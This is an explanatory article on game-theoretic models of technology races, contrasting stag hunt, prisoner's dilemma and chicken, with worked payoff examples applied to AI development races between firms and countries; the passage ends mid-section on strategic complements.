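# Multiple equilibria and the stag hunt in risky technology races

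## The stag hunt and what it has to do with a technology race

A technology race is a contest in which several developers work towards the same invention and most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first. In some races, an accident at one firm or in one country would harm all the developers. Suppose there are two developers, and each can reduce the danger by taking precautions, such as extra tests or a pause, that slow it down. Each is willing to slow down if it can count on the other to do the same. Neither wants to slow down alone, because that would give up the prize and leave the rival just as likely to cause an accident. Two outcomes can then last, one in which both developers are careful and one in which both rush. Both prefer the first, but once they are rushing, neither can reach it by slowing down alone.

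Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Scholars of international relations have applied it to arms races for decades, and several writers now apply it to the race between companies, or between the United States and China, to build advanced AI. The more familiar model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side rushes no matter what it expects the other to do. The choice of model matters because a promise or an inspection that would be useless in a prisoner's dilemma can be enough in a stag hunt.

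### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the outcome, all things considered. A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff given what the other player does. A dominant strategy is a choice that is the best response to everything the other player might do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither player can gain by changing its choice alone.

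An equilibrium need not be anyone's favourite outcome, and a game can have more than one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. Game theory identifies these stable outcomes but does not predict which one the friends will reach.

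*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) gives a small example with the same feature. Two players must each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which designs a better one in turn. A player who starts gets a benefit of 1, but if either player starts, both suffer an expected damage of 3/2. Conitzer assumes that a second process adds no risk, because either all such processes end in disaster or none do, and nobody knows which. In the table, "reckless" means starting and "cautious" means holding back, and the row player's payoff comes first.

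| | Rival cautious | Rival reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0, 0 | −3/2, −1/2 |
| Reckless | −1/2, −3/2 | −1/2, −1/2 |

If the rival is cautious, a player gets 0 from caution and −1/2 from recklessness, so caution is the best response. If the rival is reckless, the player gets −3/2 from caution and −1/2 from recklessness, so recklessness is the best response. Neither choice is dominant, and all-cautious and all-reckless are both equilibria. Both players prefer the cautious one.

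Conitzer illustrates these numbers with a story that shows how recklessness can be a sensible response to recklessness. Two tenants who like candles share a duplex whose builders may have used extremely flammable materials. If the house is flammable, a single candle on either side will burn down the whole building, and a tenant living there alone would certainly not take the chance. But if the neighbour lights candles every evening, going without them protects nothing. Conitzer calls the equilibrium in which both tenants light candles crazy, and suspects that people would only reach it gradually, after years of lighting candles too small to do any harm.

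### Rousseau's hunters

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), where Rousseau imagined how the earliest humans learned to act together. To catch a deer, each hunter had to stay at his post. If a hare ran within reach of one of them, he chased it without scruple and cared little that his companions lost their meal. Rousseau used the example to illustrate shortsightedness, since his hunters gave no thought even to the next day.

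The modern game drops that premise. Its hunters can look ahead, but they may still leave their posts because each is unsure of the others. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) assigns payoffs to the hunters' choices. A hare is worth 3 to the hunter who catches it, whatever the other hunter does. A share of the deer is worth 4, but a hunter who waits for the deer alone gets nothing. Both hunting deer is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. A pessimist hunts hare, as does a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal, since an even chance of 4 is worth only 2. The hunters need what Skyrms calls "a measure of trust" to reach the better equilibrium. Some writers therefore call it an assurance game, a name Skyrms traces to a 1967 article by Amartya Sen.

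A developer that takes precautions in a technology race is like the hunter who waits for the deer, because it benefits only if the other developer does the same. The word "safe" can therefore be confusing, since the hunter who plays safe takes the hare, while a developer that is cautious about the technology makes itself vulnerable to its rival.

### Four games, told apart by the order of their payoffs

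The order in which the players rank the outcomes distinguishes one game from another. The exact numbers matter much less, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out about their own payoff tables in *Against racing to AGI*. Two players with two choices each have four outcomes to rank: both are cautious, both are reckless, only the first is reckless, or only the second is. For a full list of the possible orderings, Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, refers readers to a taxonomy that Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer published in 1966. Four of these orderings are enough to begin with.

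| Game | Ranking, best to worst | Best response to caution | Best response to recklessness | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | reckless alone; both cautious; both reckless; cautious alone | reckless | reckless | both reckless |
| Stag hunt | both cautious; reckless alone; both reckless; cautious alone | cautious | reckless | both cautious, or both reckless |
| Chicken | reckless alone; both cautious; cautious alone; both reckless | reckless | cautious | one reckless, one cautious |
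| Caution always best | both cautious; reckless alone; cautious alone; both reckless | cautious | cautious | both cautious |

In some versions of the stag hunt, the two middle outcomes in a player's ranking are tied. Skyrms's hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does, and recklessness in Conitzer's table brings −1/2 whatever the other player does. The tie doesn't change the best responses.

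In a prisoner's dilemma, a racer rushes whatever it expects its rival to do, either to beat a cautious rival or to avoid losing to a reckless one. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI systems, includes one in which a defence minister's country and its main rival are both developing autonomous strike drones. If both countries accept a verifiable limit, they keep rough parity. If only the rival accepts it, the minister's country can gain a decisive edge in the air. If both press on, they pay for a dangerous arms race. Conitzer's players can also face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the benefit of recklessness is 1, each reckless player causes damage of 3/4 to both players, and the damage from two reckless players adds up. Recklessness then brings a player 1/4 against a cautious rival, where caution would bring 0, and −1/2 against a reckless one, where caution would bring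 −3/4. Both players therefore rush and get −1/2 each, when they would have got 0 if both had held back.

Doubling the damage from each player to 3/2, with the damages still adding up, turns this into the game in which caution is always best. If the rival holds back, a player gets 0 by holding back too and −1/2 by going ahead. If the rival goes ahead, the player gets −3/2 from the rival's damage by holding back and −2 by going ahead, so it still does better to hold back. The players therefore have nothing to negotiate, except perhaps when one of them has misjudged the danger.

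Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face. A racer rushes if it expects its rival to be cautious, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but gives way if it expects the rival to be reckless, because losing is better for it than both racing recklessly. Each racer therefore gains an advantage if it can convince the other that it will not stop, for example by committing early or appearing not to understand the danger.

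The table leaves out the ranking game theorists call deadlock, in which both players prefer rushing together to holding back together. Conitzer's players are in a deadlock when the damages add up but each amounts to only a quarter of the benefit. Deadlock is easy to confuse with the prisoner's dilemma because recklessness is dominant in both. In the laboratory game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player gets 2 in a single round if both choose the unsafe option and 1 if both choose the safe one, so the round taken by itself is a deadlock. Over the whole race the comparison can reverse, because unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who always play safe can expect 59 each, while two who always play unsafe can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety is better for both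 once the chance of disaster passes about 13 percent.

### What assurance can and cannot do

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would still rush even if an inspector trusted by both sides truthfully reported that its rival was taking every precaution. With Conitzer's numbers, recklessness would bring the developer 1/4 and caution 0. Only a change in the payoffs would help, such as a penalty for rushing or a smaller prize. In the stag hunt, the same report can be enough to make the developer cautious, without any penalty, because a developer that is sure of its rival's caution has no reason to be reckless.

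Both developers need assurance. Each will be cautious only if it expects the other to be cautious, so each must also believe that the other is assured. An inspection regime that reassures only one government may therefore achieve nothing.

In a game of chicken, assurance can do harm. If a racer assures its rival that it will be cautious whatever the rival does, the rival has more reason to rush.

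Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so the two games are less distinct than the table suggests. Skyrms starts from a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, 4 to a lone defector and 1 to its victim. After every round there is a 60 percent chance of another, so a game lasts two and a half rounds on average. Skyrms allows two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever. Two players who both follow the conditional strategy get 7.5 each on average. A permanent defector who meets a conditional cooperator gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, which averages 7 in total. Against a permanent defector, defecting brings 5 and conditional cooperation 4. Cooperation is now the best response to cooperation, and defection to defection, which makes the game a stag hunt.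 The prospect of future rounds turns the problem into one of trust but does not remove it. Repetition can help in a technology race only if there are later rounds, and a race that somebody can win once and for all may have none.

### From the hunt to the arms race

Kenneth Waltz, a founder of the structural school in international relations, drew on Rousseau's stag hunt in *Man, the State, and War* (1959), as *The Rousseauian roots of neorealism* (Clarkson, 2025) recounts. But the standard reference for the stag hunt as a model of arms races is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), which gives each outcome of the hunt a military counterpart. Trapping the stag together corresponds to mutual disarmament, which is everyone's first choice. The second choice is being armed while the others are not, the third is an arms competition with a high risk of war, and the last is being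 disarmed while the others are armed.

Jervis argues that a hunter may spoil the outcome everyone most wants because he does not understand the situation, cannot resist a rabbit, or fears that another hunter is unreliable. Voicing that fear makes things worse, since it gives the others more reason to expect him to leave the hunt, and so more reason to leave it themselves. A hunter who must eat today to survive may also take the rabbit, even though he prefers venison and trusts his companions, because he would starve if he were wrong about them.

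The security dilemma in Jervis's title, a term John Herz coined, is that the measures a state takes to make itself safer tend to make other states less safe. Jervis explicitly said that the plain stag hunt lacks this feature, because a hunter who stays at his post threatens nobody. States that would be content with the status quo can still frighten one another by arming, and their fear then makes the reckless outcome harder to leave. Similarly, a developer that speeds up only to avoid falling behind gives its rival the same reason to speed up.

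A player can also fail to recognize a stag hunt because it leaves out an outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on rival railways towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum considers Britain building alone, Russia building alone, and both building, and concludes that Britain had better build, but it omits the case in which neither builds. Without that case, nobody can tell whether the two empires faced a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because a player prefers joint restraint to going ahead alone in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

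### Prize, damage and precaution

The ranking a race produces depends on what the players stand to win and lose. The prize value, V, is what a racer gains by winning rather than losing, with the loser's payoff set at zero, so V includes the fear of defeat. When American officials argued over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, its advocates warned, in a line Jervis quotes, that "if we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The catastrophe they had in mind was defeat, so they were in effect claiming that V was enormous.

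The catastrophe damage, D, is the loss each racer suffers if the shared danger comes true, whoever caused it. The damage-to-prize ratio, D/V, usually matters more than D itself. At a ratio of 10, a racer would lose ten times as much in the catastrophe as it would gain by winning. Roussel and colleagues scale their model in much the same way, measuring the loss from an uncontrolled superintelligence against the value of winning safely, and they let that loss exceed the prize.

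Precaution is anything that lowers the chance of the catastrophe but slows development. Roussel and colleagues compare it to a tax on capability. They reduce it to a choice between pausing and racing because, they argue, governments decide in roughly that form. In their model, a winner that paused causes no catastrophe, while a winner that raced causes one with a probability of 15 percent, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The binary choice is a simplification, since real developers can be more or less careful. Conitzer adds that this is partly up to the players, who could make the choice binary by agreeing on a clear red line.

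The size of the damage has to be considered together with its probability. If D is ten times V and a reckless developer brings a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, the expected damage is one and a half times the prize. That is the same ratio as in Conitzer's stag hunt table, although both of his players can collect the benefit, whereas a race usually has one winner. When the expected damage is small relative to the prize, rushing is the best response whatever the other developer does. As the expected damage grows, caution can become the best response to caution. How much a second reckless developer adds to the danger from the first determines how large D/V must be for that to happen, and whether rushing together also remains stable.

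## When caution and recklessness are both stable

Two identical racers compete for a prize worth V, and each chooses to be cautious or reckless without seeing the other's choice. If they choose alike, each wins with probability 1/2. If only one is reckless, it wins with probability q, which is greater than 1/2, and its rival wins with probability 1 − q. A catastrophe happens with probability p0 if neither racer is reckless, p1 if one is, and p2 if both are. Each racer loses D if it happens. For now, suppose the winner keeps the prize even if there is a catastrophe. A racer's expected payoff is then its chance of winning times V, minus the probability of catastrophe times D.

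| | Rival cautious | Rival reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | V/2 − p0·D | (1 − q)V − p1·D |
| Reckless | qV − p1·D | V/2 − p2·D |

### Two thresholds for one ratio

Suppose first that the rival is cautious. By rushing, a racer raises its chance of winning from 1/2 to q, which is worth (q − 1/2)V. It also raises the probability of catastrophe from p0 to p1, at an expected cost of (p1 − p0)D. Caution is a best response if the cost is at least as large as the gain:

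D/V ≥ (q − 1/2) / (p1 − p0)

Now suppose the rival is reckless. By rushing too, a racer raises its chance of winning from 1 − q to 1/2. That step is exactly as large as the step from 1/2 to q, so it is again worth (q − 1/2)V. But the probability of catastrophe now rises from p1 to p2. Recklessness is a best response if the gain is at least as large as the cost:

D/V ≤ (q − 1/2) / (p2 − p1)

When both conditions hold, all-cautious and all-reckless are both equilibria, and the race is a stag hunt. The gain from speed is the same in both comparisons, so the thresholds can differ only because of added risk, which is the increase in the probability of catastrophe when one more racer turns reckless. Some range of ratios satisfies both conditions only if the first reckless racer adds more risk than the second, that is, if p1 − p0 is greater than p2 − p1.

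Both racers prefer the cautious equilibrium at every ratio, because rushing together adds risk and still leaves each with a one-half chance of winning. Deadlock, in which both would rather rush together than hold back together, therefore cannot arise in this model. It could arise in a real race if the racers also valued having the technology sooner, whoever won.

### An example with numbers

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a lone reckless racer beats a cautious rival 80 percent of the time, and that the probability of catastrophe is 2 percent with no reckless racer, 12 percent with one and 15 percent with two. If racers who behave alike have equal chances, recklessness raises a racer's chance of winning by 30 percentage points whatever the rival does. Let D/V be the loss from catastrophe divided by the value of winning. The first reckless racer adds 10 percentage points of risk, so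 mutual caution is stable when D/V is at least 0.3/0.10 = 3. The second adds 3 points, so mutual recklessness is stable when D/V is at most 0.3/0.03 = 10. Both are stable when D/V is between 3 and 10.

With the prize set at 100, three values of the damage show what happens below the band, inside it and above it.

| Damage D | Both cautious | Reckless alone | Cautious alone | Both reckless | Game |
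|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 46 | 56 | −4 | 20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 500 | 40 | 20 | −40 | −25 | Stag hunt |
| 1,200 | 26 | −64 | −124 | −130 | Caution always best |

When the damage is 500, a racer's payoff falls from 40 to 20 if it alone abandons joint caution, and from −25 to −40 if it alone abandons joint recklessness. Both outcomes are therefore stable, although each racer is 65 better off when both are cautious.

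The same result gives a limit on the risk worth taking. If D is five times V, an extra 30 percentage points of chance at the prize is worth at most 6 percentage points of extra catastrophe risk. The first racer to become reckless would add 10 points, which is over the limit, so neither racer wants to abandon caution while the other is cautious. Once one racer is reckless, the other would add only 3 points by joining, so it prefers to be reckless too.

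A greater advantage from speed moves the whole band upward. The band would run from 1 to about 3.3 if a lone reckless racer won 60 percent of the time, and from 4.5 to 15 if it won 95 percent of the time. Doubling all three probabilities of catastrophe halves both thresholds, so the band would run from 1.5 to 5. A more dangerous technology can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, or a stag hunt into a game in which caution is always best.

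The upper threshold is much more sensitive to error than the lower one, because it depends on the small difference between p1 and p2. If the risk from two reckless racers were 13 percent instead of 15, the upper threshold would rise from 10 to 30. If the risk were 20 percent, the threshold would fall to 3.75. So to tell whether the race is a stag hunt, one would need to know both the danger from an all-out race and how much of that danger would remain if one racer held back.

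The three games also appear in the same order in a model where firms can change speed at any time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that the danger depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. They find that racing is the only equilibrium at low hazard rates, racing and pacing are both equilibria at intermediate rates, and pacing is the only equilibrium at high rates.

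### When the second reckless racer adds more risk

If a single reckless racer in the example brings a risk of 5 percent instead of 12, with the other figures unchanged, the first reckless racer adds 3 points and the second adds 10. The thresholds then swap order, so recklessness stops being a best response to recklessness at a ratio of 3, but caution does not become a best response to caution until the ratio reaches 10. Between those ratios, neither universal caution nor universal recklessness is an equilibrium.

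With a prize of 100 and damage of 500, two cautious racers now get 40 each, and a lone reckless one gets 55. Its cautious rival gets −5, but would get −25 by being reckless too. This is a game of chicken, in which one racer is reckless and the other stays cautious. The danger could take this form if, for example, the emergency services could contain one accident but not two at once.

Kunreuther and Heal (2002) point out in *Interdependent Security* that vaccination has a similar structure. A person has no reason to get vaccinated if everyone else has been, because they are in no danger of catching the disease, but they have a strong reason if hardly anyone has. In equilibrium, some people get vaccinated and others do not, even if they are all identical.

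If each reckless racer adds the same amount of risk, the two thresholds coincide, and there is no range in which caution and recklessness are both stable. The race changes directly from a prisoner's dilemma to a game in which caution is always best. The same happened in Conitzer's game when the damages from the two processes added up. It was a stag hunt only when the second process added no danger to the first.

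### How the source of the danger shapes the band

The pattern of added risk depends on how a catastrophe would happen. To compare some possibilities, suppose that cautious racers cause no risk, that recklessness can bring a 10 percent risk, and that a lone reckless racer still wins 80 percent of the time.

| How the catastrophe comes about | Risk with one reckless racer | Risk with two | Both outcomes stable when D/V is |
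|---|---|---|---|
| One reckless racer is enough for the full risk | 10% | 10% | 3 or more |
| Each reckless racer may cause an accident independently | 10% | 19% | 3 to 3.33 |
| Only the winner's system can cause it | 8% | 10% | 3.75 to 15 |

If both racers would use the same method, and that method is either safe or fatal no matter who tries it, as in Conitzer's stag hunt, then one reckless racer creates as much risk as two. Whether a catastrophe happens also does not depend on who wins, because a reckless loser would have used the method too.

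If each reckless racer has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, independent accidents give a very narrow band. The second reckless racer adds 9 percentage points to the total risk instead of 10, because in one case out of ten the first would have caused the catastrophe anyway. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) is named for the idea that a catastrophe cannot do its damage twice. At 50 percent, the second racer adds only half as much risk as the first, and the band runs from 0.6 to 1.2.

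In Kunreuther and Heal's model of airline security, caution and recklessness are both stable over a range of screening costs. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bomb may still reach its plane in a bag that another airline accepted. In their numerical example, an airline that does not screen has a 10 percent chance of a bomb among its own bags, a partner that does not screen has a 20 percent chance of passing one on, and an explosion costs 1,000. If the partner screens, screening saves the airline an expected 100. If the partner does not, screening saves only 80, because in a fifth of cases the partner's bomb would have destroyed the plane anyway. Screening costs 95, so each airline wants to screen only if the other does. At any cost between 80 and 100, there is one equilibrium in which both airlines screen and another in which neither does.

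The cost of screening plays the same part in this model as the loss of speed in a race, although airlines do not compete for a prize. The model also applies when one failure can harm everybody, as on a computer network where a hacker who breaks into one machine may be able to reach all the others. Kunreuther and Heal show that the benefit of protecting one more machine approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. In a very large network, an owner who expects all the others to stay unprotected therefore has no reason to pay for protection, although it may still be worthwhile if the others are protected. The same arithmetic applies to reckless developers whose accidents are independent. If each has a 10 percent risk of causing an accident, the tenth developer adds only 3.9 percentage points to the chance of at least one accident.

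Accidents may also be partly related, because developers who copy each other's methods are likely to copy each other's mistakes. Suppose that in half the cases where one reckless racer's system would fail, the other's would fail too. Two reckless racers then create a 15 percent risk, of which the second adds 5 percentage points, and the band runs from 3 to 6. The more flaws the developers share, the less either can reduce the risk by being careful alone.

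In some models only the winner's system matters, because the first sufficiently powerful system determines the outcome for everyone. Roussel and colleagues assume this, and in their model only a winner that raced can cause a catastrophe. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of teams that skimp on safety to finish first, also assumes that only the winner's system matters. In the figures above, a reckless racer with a cautious rival creates an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, because it wins 80 percent of the time and a reckless winner causes a catastrophe 10 percent of the time. If the rival becomes reckless too, the winner is certain to be reckless and the risk rises to 10 percent. The increase is only 2 percentage points because the rival's caution reduced the risk only in the one race in five that the rival would have won.

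The band in this third case widens as speed becomes more decisive. Its upper threshold is q/(1 − q) times its lower one, which is a factor of 4 when q is 80 percent and 19 when q is 95 percent. If a lone reckless racer were certain to win, its rival's caution would protect no one, and there would be no upper threshold.

### Why the upper limit can vanish

The risk of a catastrophe, however large, makes a sensible racer cautious only if the racer's own caution reduces the probability of the catastrophe. When p1 and p2 are equal, a racer that faces a reckless rival expects the same damage whether it rushes or not. Its choice then depends only on the prize, which it would still enjoy if the catastrophe did not occur.

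Suppose one reckless racer is enough to create the full 10 percent risk, the prize is 100 and the damage is 10,000. Two cautious racers get 50 each, while two reckless ones get −950 each. But a racer that turned cautious while the other kept rushing would get −980, because it would give up 30 worth of prize without reducing the risk. That difference of 30 would be the same if the damage were a hundred times larger.

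The same cancellation occurs in models of the race as a choice of when to invest. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) describes a leader, which deploys first, and a follower. The leader pays an investment cost and, if safety research has succeeded, gets the larger share of the value. If the research has failed, both suffer the full damage. Because both expect the same damage, the value at which leading becomes better than following does not depend on the damage.

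*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the result a "suicide region", where going first is better than coming second even though going first has a negative expected value. The paper concludes that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. The cancellation alone does not establish that, because it comes from comparing a leader with a follower, which assumes that somebody deploys. Whether a joint pause could last depends on how it compares with deploying while the rival pauses, and the damage does affect that comparison. In the example with a damage of 10,000, a racer that broke a joint pause would see its payoff fall from 50 to −920.

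An upper limit may also exist but be too high to matter. If the second reckless racer added a tenth of a percentage point of risk, the limit in the example would be a ratio of 300, meaning that a racer would rush alongside a reckless rival unless it thought the catastrophe at least 300 times as bad as winning was good. It might well think that about human extinction, but it would not about a severe industrial accident.

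### RAND's model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic and military relevance. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI first.

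The country that comes first receives A, and the other receives B, its gain from adopting the technology later. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x < 1/2.

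| | Rival baseline | Rival accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerated | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

A country that accelerates against a baseline rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. Abraham and colleagues distinguish two worlds by which of these amounts is larger. If c is smaller, acceleration is dominant and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, joint baseline and joint acceleration are both equilibria, and both countries prefer joint baseline. They call this second world a coordination game, and it ranks the outcomes as a stag hunt does, so the paper's title describes only one of the two worlds.

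If its rival accelerates, a country faces c, the expected damage from a reckless racer, whether or not it accelerates too. Accelerating does not increase that damage and gains the country (0.5 − x)(A − B), so joint acceleration is an equilibrium in both worlds. In the terms used above, the prize value is A − B and q is 1 − x. RAND's condition on c is the lower threshold, and there is no upper threshold.

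Suppose, for illustration, that A is 120, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The dividing line is then 0.3 × 100 = 30. At a cost of 20, a country gets 80 if it accelerates alone and 70 if both keep to the baseline, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 50, a country gets 50 if it accelerates alone, 70 if both keep to the baseline, 20 if both accelerate, and −10 if it keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates.

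For joint baseline to be stable, the cost has to exceed only the part of the advantage that acceleration can be expected to secure, which is always less than half of A − B. With the figures above, joint baseline is stable even though the cost of 40 is well below the advantage of 100. Abraham and colleagues often summarise their result as a contest between the risk and the advantage of coming first, but their formula is more favourable to caution than that summary suggests.

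In the repeated version, AGI may take many rounds of investment to arrive, and it can arrive only once. In every round before that, each country earns an interim return that depends on both countries' choices. If each round has a 90 percent chance of passing without AGI, nine such rounds go by on average. In the earlier case where c is 20, accelerating alone gains 10 on balance. If each country fixes its choice for the whole race, joint baseline becomes stable once its interim return is about 1.1 higher per round than the return from accelerating alone, because over nine rounds that difference adds up to the gain of 10.

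The countries might instead keep to the baseline until one of them accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. The country that accelerates first improves its odds for only one round but faces the danger until AGI arrives. If interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, and each round again has a 90 percent chance of passing without AGI, RAND's condition requires c to exceed only 3 instead of 30. This result depends on the other country noticing the acceleration within a round, and Abraham and colleagues stress that punishment is useless without a way to detect a breach.

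The paper lists many simplifications. The two countries have the same payoffs, the same information and the same view of the risks, and there are no other countries or independent firms. In reality, the follower might learn from the leader and do better. Haste might cause minor accidents that turn the public against the technology and slow the hasty country down. The chance that AGI arrives might grow from round to round, and a more valuable AGI might also be more dangerous.

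The most important simplification affecting the band of two equilibria is that c stays the same when the second country accelerates. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a larger loss from joint acceleration would change the game. Suppose the dividing line is 30 and one country accelerating imposes a loss of 40 on each. If both accelerating raises that loss to 60, the second country adds 20 and both equilibria survive. If the loss rises to 80, the second country adds 40, and keeping to the baseline is best even against an accelerating rival, so the band again has an upper limit.

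A variable cost also makes chicken more plausible. The paper dismisses chicken as unrealistic for AGI because, in its fixed-cost model, the baseline country would have to be the more likely winner. But if the cost were 10 with one country accelerating and 50 with two, a country would accelerate against a baseline rival and hold back against an accelerating one, even with x at 0.2.

### If the catastrophe also destroys the prize

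So far we have assumed that the winner keeps the prize even if a catastrophe happens. That makes sense if the prize is military superiority and the catastrophe is a pandemic that the winner survives, but it makes less sense if the catastrophe kills everyone. Suppose instead that the racers can enjoy the prize only if no catastrophe happens, and let D measure the harm from a catastrophe beyond the loss of the prize. Suppose also that the probability of catastrophe does not depend on which racer wins.

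In the original example, with risks of 2, 12 and 15 percent, a lone reckless racer wins 80 percent of the time but enjoys the prize only 70.4 percent of the time. If both racers are cautious, each enjoys it 49 percent of the time. Rushing alone therefore gains 21.4 percentage points instead of 30, and caution becomes stable at a ratio of 0.214/0.10, or about 2.1. Against a reckless rival, rushing raises the chance of enjoying the prize from 17.6 to 42.5 percent, a gain of 24.9 points, so recklessness stays stable up to a ratio of 0.249/0.03, or 8.3. Caution and recklessness are therefore both stable between about 2.1 and 8.3, instead of between 3 and 10.

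Both thresholds fall because a racer that adds to the danger now puts its own winnings at risk. The change is modest when the probabilities are low, and losing the prize is a weak deterrent by itself. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a disaster leaves every team with a payoff of zero. That is worse than losing to a team that avoids disaster, unless the teams are complete enemies who place no value on a rival's success. In the present example, losing is always worth nothing, so when D is zero a disaster is no worse than losing. Caution is then a best response to caution only if a lone reckless racer would raise the risk to about 39 percent or more.

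The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also assumes that doom replaces the prize, but it models caution as not building at all. If only one side builds, that side is sure to come first, and it succeeds unless its AI is misaligned, meaning that the AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. The author finds that the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the probability of doom reaches W/(W + D), where W is how much better winning is than nobody building, and D is how much worse doom is than nobody building. This threshold is 10 percent if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

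The fear of losing has no effect on this crossover. If both sides stop, nobody can lose, so a side that values a joint halt has no defeat to avoid by breaking it. When cautious racers only slow down, as in the simple model, one of them will still win, so a greater fear of defeat raises V and makes caution harder to sustain. In this respect, an agreement to stop may be more stable than an agreement to be careful, provided that both sides really would stop.

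The post's game remains a stag hunt however high the risk of doom, short of certainty, because a side that holds back while its rival builds cannot affect whether the rival's AI is safe. In a comment, the author adds that this changes if the losing side's misaligned AI can also cause doom. Building when the rival is also building then adds to the danger, and once the danger is large enough, holding back is best whatever the rival does.

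### Racers that differ

Real racers are unlikely to have identical stakes, so the ratio of damage to prize may differ between them. With the risks and odds of the original example, joint caution is an equilibrium only if both racers' ratios are at least 3, and joint recklessness only if both are at most 10.

Suppose one government values victory so highly that its ratio is 2, while its rival's ratio is 5. The first government will rush whatever its rival does. The rival would have been cautious if the first government were, but now it rushes too, so the cautious equilibrium disappears. If the first government is more fearful and its ratio is 12, it will always be cautious. Its rival can count on that and is cautious too, so the reckless equilibrium disappears instead.

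With ratios of 2 and 12, one side rushes and the other holds back. Identical racers could split this way only in a game of chicken, but here neither side's choice depends on the other's. Heal and Kunreuther describe the same possibilities for two airlines with different screening costs. When both costs are moderate, either both airlines screen or neither does. When one cost is high enough and the other low enough, the only equilibrium is for the airline with the lower cost to screen and the other not to. In their earlier numerical example, this would require one cost above 100 and the other below 80.

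Racers may also differ in how much they gain from speed. Suppose two racers have an even chance when they choose alike, but one wins 70 percent of the time when it alone is reckless and the other wins 90 percent. The second has more to gain by breaking joint caution, and would do so if the damage were less than 4 times the prize. The second also has less to lose by turning cautious when both are reckless, because the first gains less from being the only reckless racer. It would turn cautious once the damage passed about 6.7 times the prize. Both equilibria therefore exist only when the damage is between 4 and 6.7 times the prize. In this example, inequality narrows the range in which the race is a stag hunt from both ends, although the average advantage of speed is the same as before.

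Disagreement about the danger has the same effect as a difference in stakes. Suppose both governments face a ratio of 5. One believes, as in the example, that the first reckless racer would add 10 points of risk, while the other believes it would add only 4. On the second government's estimate, matching the other's caution is worthwhile only if the ratio is at least 7.5, so it rushes. Even if the first government understands the danger, there is no cautious equilibrium unless it can change the second's mind.

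## Why one developer's precaution can make another's worthwhile

So far each racer has been either cautious or reckless, but a real developer also decides how cautious to be. It can test a new system for a week or for six months, and it can hold back all or part of its risky work. The amount of precaution worth taking may depend on how much the rival takes. The direction and strength of that effect determine whether the race still has both a cautious and a reckless equilibrium.

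### Complements and substitutes

Precautions are strategic complements if greater precaution by one racer makes additional precaution more worthwhile for the others, and strategic substitutes if it makes it less worthwhile. Let s_i be racer i's precaution, s_j its rival's, and u_i racer i's payoff. The derivative ∂u_i/∂s_i measures what racer i gains from a small increase in its own precaution, and the cross-effect ∂²u_i/∂s_i∂s_j measures how that gain changes as the rival becomes more careful. Precautions are complements if the cross-effect is positive and substitutes if it is negative.

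A racer can benefit from its rival's precaution without having any reason to match it. Vaccinations, for example, are substitutes.

Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985) introduced the terms "strategic complements" and "strategic substitutes" in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a study of firms that compete in more than one market. Prices are usually complements, because a price cut by one firm gives its competitor a reason to cut too. Quantities are usually substitutes, because a firm that expects its competitor to produce more does better to produce less.

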